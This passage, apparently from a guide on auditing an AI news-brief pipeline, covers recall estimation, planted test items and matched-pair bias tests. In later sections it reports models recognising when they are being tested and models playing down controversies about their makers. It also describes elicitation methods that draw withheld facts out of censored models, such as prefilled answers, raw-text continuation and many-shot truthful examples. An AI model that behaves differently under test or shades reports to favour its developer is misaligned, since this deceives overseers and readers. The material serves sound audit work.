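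Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out that most stopping rules for this kind of review have no valid statistical guarantee. They developed rules that do, based on random samples. They also found that reading on after reaching the recall target is a major source of unnecessary work. Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, sample documents throughout the review, adjusting each document's chance of selection as they go, to estimate how many relevant documents are still unread.

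### Language models that screen research papers

Some of the best recent evidence on language models as filters comes from systematic reviews, where people have often already screened the same papers. The results vary greatly. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test of 18 models on three medical reviews. In 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review, the model missed more than half the relevant papers. One model found none of the 172 relevant papers in a review but still had an accuracy of 96%, like the filter described earlier that rejects everything.

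Choosing a model by the wrong measure can therefore lose many relevant papers. In one set of 9,695 software-engineering papers, the model with the best accuracy lost 63.3% of the relevant ones. The model with the best score on a measure that weights one missed paper the same as ten false alarms lost 5.8%. Madeyski and colleagues also found that only 7 of the 29 studies they examined reported full counts of correct and incorrect decisions. The 18-model test left out papers that a model couldn't classify. Madeyski and colleagues say such papers should go to a person and count as kept.

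Other tests found much higher recall. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* compared four models on five clinical questions:

| Model | Relevant papers kept (95% interval) | Irrelevant papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% (67–94%) | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% (72–96%) | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% (81–98%) | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% (81–98%) | 80% |

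The models that kept more of the relevant papers also kept more of the irrelevant ones, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models by recall. All four models are now old.

Even a very small model can work if it is trained for one particular review. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 1.2 billion parameters and ran it on 8,277 papers. It kept 91.18% of the papers a human coder had included and rejected 86.38% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 34 papers were relevant and that the model missed three, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

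Even perfect recall scores need this caution. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that people finally selected, along with 96 others. The researchers had told it to keep anything marked "maybe". With only 13 studies, true recall could still be as low as 79%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* also reports perfect recall with many false alarms, and its authors think this may be partly because they designed their prompt to keep as much as possible.

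By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* measured recalls of 67.5% and 80% for two Llama models and concluded that neither should exclude papers without human review. It also calls for future studies to report patterns in what models miss, which an overall recall figure does not show.

None of these studies tested a stopping rule, because the models classified every paper. All of them measured recall against human decisions, so a paper that people wrongly excluded counts as a false alarm if the model kept it and as a correct rejection if the model also excluded it.

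### Estimating losses from two filters

Capture–recapture can estimate how many documents two filters both missed. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in a later catch have marks.

Suppose two filters search the same collection independently. People check the results and find that filter A kept 60 relevant documents and filter B kept 50, with 40 in common. B found 40 of A's 60, which suggests that B's recall is two thirds. If 50 documents are two thirds of the total, the total is 75:

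$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of documents each filter found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 documents, so the formula implies that about five are missing. The analyst gets this estimate without reading the discarded documents, and its random error is about six documents either way.

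The estimate relies on the filters being independent, meaning that a document A finds is no more likely than any other relevant document to be found by B. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the filters' recalls, $p_{AB}$ the share of relevant documents that both find, and $N$ the true total. Apart from random error, the method gives

$$\hat{N} = N \, \frac{p_A \, p_B}{p_{AB}}$$

If the filters tend to find the same documents, $p_{AB}$ is larger than $p_A p_B$ and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents, and 25 of them are in a local language that neither filter handles. The filters could still find 60 and 50 of the other 75, with 40 in common. The estimate would again be 75 relevant documents, including five that both filters missed, but they would actually have missed 30.

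Two language models trained on similar data are likely to have this problem, because they will probably do badly on the same material. The embedding models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, for example, had the same bias, favouring documents that repeated a name over documents that contained the answer. Close agreement between two such models may therefore mean only that they have the same weaknesses. A keyword search and an embedding model make a better pair, though both will miss a page whose text the scanning software garbled. If two filters tend to find different documents, their results overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

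The same idea can help decide when to stop reading. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related statistical method to estimate how many relevant documents remain. The method doesn't work directly with the usual kind of review, in which software keeps updating one ranking, so the researchers designed a new way of selecting documents. In simulations, one cautious version of their stopping rule achieved recall similar to that of earlier methods with less reading.

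### Documents the pipeline never collected

A sample of the discard pile can't contain a document the collector never fetched, and neither can the results of two filters that search the same collection. If the pipeline collected nothing from the provincial newspaper, an elusion test could correctly find no relevant discards while the analyst missed everything the newspaper reported.

Capture–recapture can account for some of these documents if the second list comes from outside the pipeline. Suppose a colleague in the region notes every relevant report she sees in a week, without looking at the brief. If she lists 25 and the collector fetched 15 of them, the collector's recall is roughly 60%, before the filter has rejected anything. With only 25 reports, the true figure could be from about 40% to 80%. The estimate will also be too high if she gets her news from the same websites as the collector.

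## Testing with planted items and matched pairs

The colleague's list can only test the pipeline on what happened that week. If nobody set up a field hospital, the analyst doesn't learn whether her brief would have reported one. To find out, she can put a report of one into the pipeline herself and check whether it appears in the brief.

### Planting known facts

The analyst starts from her list of collection requirements and writes facts that would answer them, such as a new fuel contract or tents with beds behind a garrison. For each planted item she also writes a closed question, as in the fact-listing check, so that nobody can later accept a vague phrase in the brief as good enough.

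She should vary the items as much as her real documents do. They should include facts at the start of short news stories and deep in budget reports, from agencies and provincial papers, and in both plain and bureaucratic language. Otherwise, a good result may show only that the pipeline can handle English news stories with the main point in the first line.

A two-page brief has no room for 60 extra facts, so planting them all on one day would make them crowd each other out. It is better to rerun old days, with one item in each run. Suppose the engineers rerun 60 archived days three times, planting an item before a different step each time (the results are invented):

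| Planted before | Items | Lost in filtering | Lost in retrieval | Lost in writing | In the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 60 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 30 |
| Retrieval | 60 | – | 12 | 14 | 34 |
| Writing | 60 | – | – | 18 | 42 |

The first row alone would show where each item disappeared, if the engineers track it by its document number. But only 43 of those items reached the writing model, and those had already passed the filter and the search. Planting more items directly into the later steps gives better evidence about them.

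Collection is harder to test this way because the planted item has to be on the web. The engineers can publish harmless pages containing unguessable codes, as Chen and colleagues did, and check how much of each page the collector retrieves. This shows whether the collector loses parts of pages, but not whether the source list includes the right newspapers, because the engineers have to add their own site to the list first.

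### How many items are enough

The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to planted items. If the analyst plants 59 items and the AI loses none, she can say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. To support a rate below 1%, she needs 299 items with no loss. If the AI loses three of the 59, her best estimate is about 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 13%.

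These figures cover only the kind of item she planted. If 49 of the 59 items imitate international press reports and ten imitate local ones, all ten local items could survive even if the pipeline loses a quarter of such reports. She needs 59 local items to make the same claim about the local press. Using 59 rewordings of one story doesn't count as 59 tests either, because the pipeline will probably treat them all alike.

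### Realism and contamination

Planted items can be easier to find than real ones. Someone who writes a test article tends to put the important fact first and leave out everything else. The embedding models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested gave higher scores to documents like that, so the real report on the garrison would score lower than the planted one.

One remedy is to take a real document and change a single fact in it. Karkehabadi and colleagues set three conditions for such replacements, and these also suit planted items. The replacement must change the meaning rather than reword the old fact, keep the same type of fact and form of words, and be grammatical and plausible in context. For example, "three lorries" can become "thirty lorries" in a report about a large depot, but not in one about a village shop.

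The analyst can also check whether planted items are realistic by comparing them with real ones. If 95% of the planted facts reach the brief but a fact-listing check finds that only 70% of comparable real facts do, the planted items are too easy.

The more convincing a planted item is, the more harm it can do if it escapes the test. An official who reads a planted report about a field hospital in the morning brief may act on it. Running the tests on a separate copy of the pipeline avoids most of this risk, but the copy must not share a search index or an agent's saved history with the live system. The engineers should keep a register of every planted document outside the pipeline and delete the documents after each run. They shouldn't publish false news on the open web for a test, because other people's collectors would pick it up and nobody could recall it.

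### Systems that recognise a test

A model that detects a planted item may treat it differently from a real one. In an early case, testers inserted a sentence into a long text and had Claude 3 Opus search for it. The model wrote that the sentence might have been put there as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which was which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But because the researchers asked the models outright, the scores don't measure how often models identify tests unprompted. A single test article among thousands may also be harder to recognise than a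 whole test session.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models change their behaviour little when they say they are being tested. It still calls test recognition the blind spot of any test based on behaviour, and I think that is right, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

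The analyst can mix planted and real documents and ask a model, or a colleague, to pick out the planted ones. If the guesses are much better than chance, she should rewrite the items. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a session seemed depended partly on which model had produced it, mainly because of the model's style, so she shouldn't have one model write every item. She can also have an AI judge search the tested model's reasoning for phrases such as "this might be a test", as the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) require.

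People can recognise tests too. If the company that runs the pipeline is suppressing something, it could let through every item it knows to be planted, so somebody outside the company should write the items and keep the answers.

### Matched pairs

Planted items show how much the pipeline loses, but not whether it treats one kind of source worse than another. If it loses more local reports than international ones, that may be because the local reports were longer or duller. A matched pair rules out such explanations because its two items differ in only one feature.

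The analyst could attribute the report about fuel lorries to a provincial newspaper in version A and an international agency in version B. In other pairs, she could translate the article, reverse which side a quoted official takes, or replace the haulage firm with another. She inserts each version at the same position in the same archived day's material and checks whether the fact reaches the brief. Reversing a viewpoint is the hardest of these changes to make fairly, because a mayor who opposes the government may be bigger news than one who supports it.

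Suppose she tests 200 pairs that differ only in the named source:

| | Version B kept | Version B lost |
|---|---|---|
| Version A kept | 138 | 8 |
| Version A lost | 24 | 30 |

The 168 pairs in which both versions had the same fate say nothing about whether the source made a difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 32. If the source doesn't matter, each of those is like a coin toss, equally likely to have lost A or B. With $b$ pairs that lost only A and $c$ that lost only B,

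$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-8)^2}{24+8} = 8.0$$

A statistic this large would occur by chance about one time in 200 ($p \approx 0.005$). An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.007, which is the safer figure when there are few such pairs. The pipeline lost 27% of the local versions and 19% of the international ones, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 13).

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If she had treated the same results as two unrelated samples of 200 reports, $p$ would have been 0.057, and she might have dismissed the difference as luck. But if she tests 20 features that make no difference, she should expect one of them to reach $p < 0.05$ by chance, so she needs a stricter threshold when she tests many features.

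The pairs need checking too. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, left out swaps that made no medical sense, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy. It also included control pairs that replaced a name with another of the same gender and race. The analyst could create a control pair by swapping one provincial newspaper for another. If the brief changes as often as it does when she swaps in the agency, the changes aren't due to the source being local.

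### What recent audits found

The closest match to the analyst's problem is Rickman's (2025) audit of social care summaries, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman made male and female versions of the case notes of 617 older people in London and had four models summarise them. He first removed notes that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after the gender was swapped, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. He then discarded pairs whose sentences no longer had the same number of words. He also tested his measuring tools on the unsummarised pairs and dropped one tool because it scored notes differently when only the gender had changed.

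Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health for men than for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented the men's diagnoses and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the difference came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. Both models date from 2024, and Llama 3 had also prepared the notes, which may have made them easier for it to summarise. Even so, averages aren't enough, because a care manager reads one summary at a time, and a 5% average difference in word counts can include summaries that leave out specific diagnoses.

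Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested how source identity affected the choices of 12 models that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped the source labels without changing the text, showing each pair in both orders. Every model was more likely to choose an item when it carried the label of a source the model tended to favour. The difference ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points for research papers and from 19 to 65 for products.

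In ordinary searches, without swapped labels, this preference could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at cases where the model chose only one of two items and one item met one fewer requirement than the other. The model picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source, but only 2% of the time when the sources were reversed. These figures are less reliable than the label-swap results, because the researchers used the same runs to decide which sources were favoured.

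Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They trained small models to choose the better of two products, and labelled the better one with the same invented shop's name in 80% of the examples. Afterwards the models chose that shop's products 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good.

Asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor substitute for this kind of test. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated source preferences with the sources they chose when the content was the same. Depending on the model and source, the match ranged from close to almost none. Telling the models to ignore the source was largely ineffective. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that four models largely agreed in their assessments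 of 4,800 statements, but that this agreement broke down when the researchers named a source.

Preferring some sources to others is reasonable, and the Admiralty code depends on it. But a weak source is a reason to grade a report lower, not to leave it out without telling the reader.

Language has a similar effect. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave models an English question, a set of documents and a sentence that one of the documents supported. The model had to cite the right document. The researchers translated only that document and left the rest in English. The table shows how often three of the six models cited it correctly:

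| Language of the document | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 86% | 83% |
| Spanish | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Arabic | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| Swahili | 67% | 74% | 55% |

Some of the gap may come from the machine translation. The sentence to match was also always in English, which gave the English document an advantage. English documents will have the same advantage in the analyst's pipeline if she asks her questions in English. The models also favoured documents in the language of the question, so she could run each question in the local language as well.

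Without matched pairs, it can be hard to tell whether a summariser is biased or the articles it was given differ. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers compared the articles with their summaries, using McNemar's test among others, and found that the summaries were less partisan. The browsers neutralised 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. This difference may not be due to bias, because the two groups contained different articles, and the researchers' reading of examples suggests that these may have expressed their views in different ways. Swapping the parties' names in the same article would have been a better test for bias.

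### Searching for narrow triggers

A matched-pair test finds a bias only if the analyst has thought to change the right feature. If a pipeline suppresses one topic in 1,000, a small number of random tests will probably miss it. By the rule of three, the analyst would need to test about 3,000 topics for a 95% chance of including it at least once. One missing fact on that topic would still be weak evidence of suppression if the pipeline loses half of all facts anyway.

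She can save work by first asking who would gain from a gap in the brief. Her list might include the haulage firm, the ministry, the company that runs the pipeline, the developer of the model, and the governments that regulate them. For each, she makes pairs of reports that differ only in whether they criticise that organisation or a comparable one.

Complete suppression can be detected with few such pairs. If the pipeline loses the suspect's version and keeps the other in all $n$ pairs, then $p = 2 \times 0.5^n$. With 50 suspects, a suitably strict threshold is 0.05/50, or 0.001, which requires 11 pairs per suspect, or 550 in all. She would need about twice as many if the pipeline also loses half of the ordinary versions, because a pair with both versions missing is not evidence of suppression. She would need many more if the suppression is only partial.

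A company's motive to hide something is a reason to test its model, but doesn't show that the model hides it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. It found strong evidence of this in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, which presumably have as much to gain. It leaves open whether any of the companies intended this.

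Comparing models of different origin can reveal omissions that the analyst hasn't thought to test for. She gives the same passages to models from several developers, preferably in different countries, and looks for facts that only one model leaves out. If these facts cluster around one name or subject, she can test it with matched pairs. The comparison won't reveal omissions that all the models share. Lists of material that someone has already suppressed are another good source of topics to test, and the audit of DeepSeek-R1 used one.

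### Recovering what a model withholds

The earlier comparisons of Chinese and American models couldn't show whether the models withheld facts or had never learned them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) investigated this by trying to elicit the missing facts from the models.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To find out what a good answer would contain, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and that another model judged correct, which left more than 1,500 facts.

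The researchers then tried eight methods on two Qwen3 models. Some methods changed only the input. The researchers told the model to be completely honest, wrote the first words of its answer, or wrote part of the user's next message and let the model finish it. In another method, they first showed it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. They also removed the markers that identify the input as a chat and had the model continue a plain text, which presented a censored Chinese AI's evasive reply and ended where an unbiased AI's answer would begin. Other methods changed the model itself, for example by training it further on examples of honesty unrelated to China.

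The table shows the share of facts recovered from ten answers to each question. A fact counts if more of the answers stated it than contradicted it:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| User's message left for the model to finish | 53.6% | 18.4% |
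| Plain text to continue | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| 16 truthful examples | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Further training on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |

The two best methods that needed no access to the model's internals also worked on much larger models:

| Model | Ordinary question | Plain text to continue | 16 truthful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
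| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

None of the methods gave the models any information about the sensitive subjects, so the models must have learned most of these facts in training. Gaps in the training data therefore can't be the main reason for the poor answers, at least for these questions. The results don't show why the examples work, though. Filling the input with unrelated chats also helped, so the examples may work because a long conversation weakens the effect of the model's training to withhold things, rather than because they make the model more honest.

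No method removed every falsehood. With the 16 examples, 21% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 37%. Someone who didn't know the truth would have had trouble telling which statements to believe. The models could help identify untruthful answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. The researchers had excluded answers that were hard to classify, so it would do worse in everyday use.

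GPT-4.1-mini's output also determined what counted as a fact, so the test omits anything that model couldn't or wouldn't produce. If an auditor recovers nothing, the model being audited may still contain information the auditor failed to find.

The analyst can use these methods to investigate a suspicion, but not to repair the brief. The facts she needs are in this week's documents, not stored in the model, and if one model leaves them out she can give the documents to another. But if her writing model keeps leaving out a subject, and the methods show that it contains a good deal of information about that subject but normally doesn't mention it, she has a good reason to replace the model, even if she can't prove who wanted the subject left out.

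### An audit of the daily brief

No single test covers the whole pipeline. The analyst could combine the methods from this and earlier sections as follows:

| Step | Tests | What they can find | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Document counts by source | Sudden gaps, failed downloads | Daily |
| Collection | A colleague's list or a newspaper's archive; test pages with codes | Sites never visited, pages cut short | Monthly |
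| Filtering | Random sample of discards, with extra local ones | Relevant documents below the threshold | Daily, pooled by month |
| Filtering | Planted documents; pairs that differ in source or language | Uneven treatment of sources | After every change |
| Retrieval | Facts planted deep in long reports; a keyword search run alongside | Details that the vectors miss | After every change |
| Writing | Fact-listing check | Important facts missing from today's brief | Daily |
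| Writing | Planted passages; pairs that differ in viewpoint or in who is criticised; a second model | Consistent leanings, suppressed subjects | After every change |
| An agent's memory | An instruction planted early; saved history compared with each summary | Rules and findings lost in compaction | After every change |
| All steps | Pairs for each organisation with something to gain | Narrow suppression | Twice a year, or on suspicion |

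"Every change" includes updates the provider makes to a model without being asked. If the analyst can't tell when these happen, she should run those tests monthly.

Before the first run, she should write down the loss rate she will accept for each kind of source. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to accept whatever the pipeline achieved. Someone who doesn't operate the pipeline should hold the planted items and mark the results.

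When a test fails, engineers can use the exclusion record to look for the cause. If most of the 24 local reports in the McNemar example scored just below the filter's threshold, they could lower the threshold for local sources. They should then test again with new items, because a filter adjusted until the old items pass may still exclude others.
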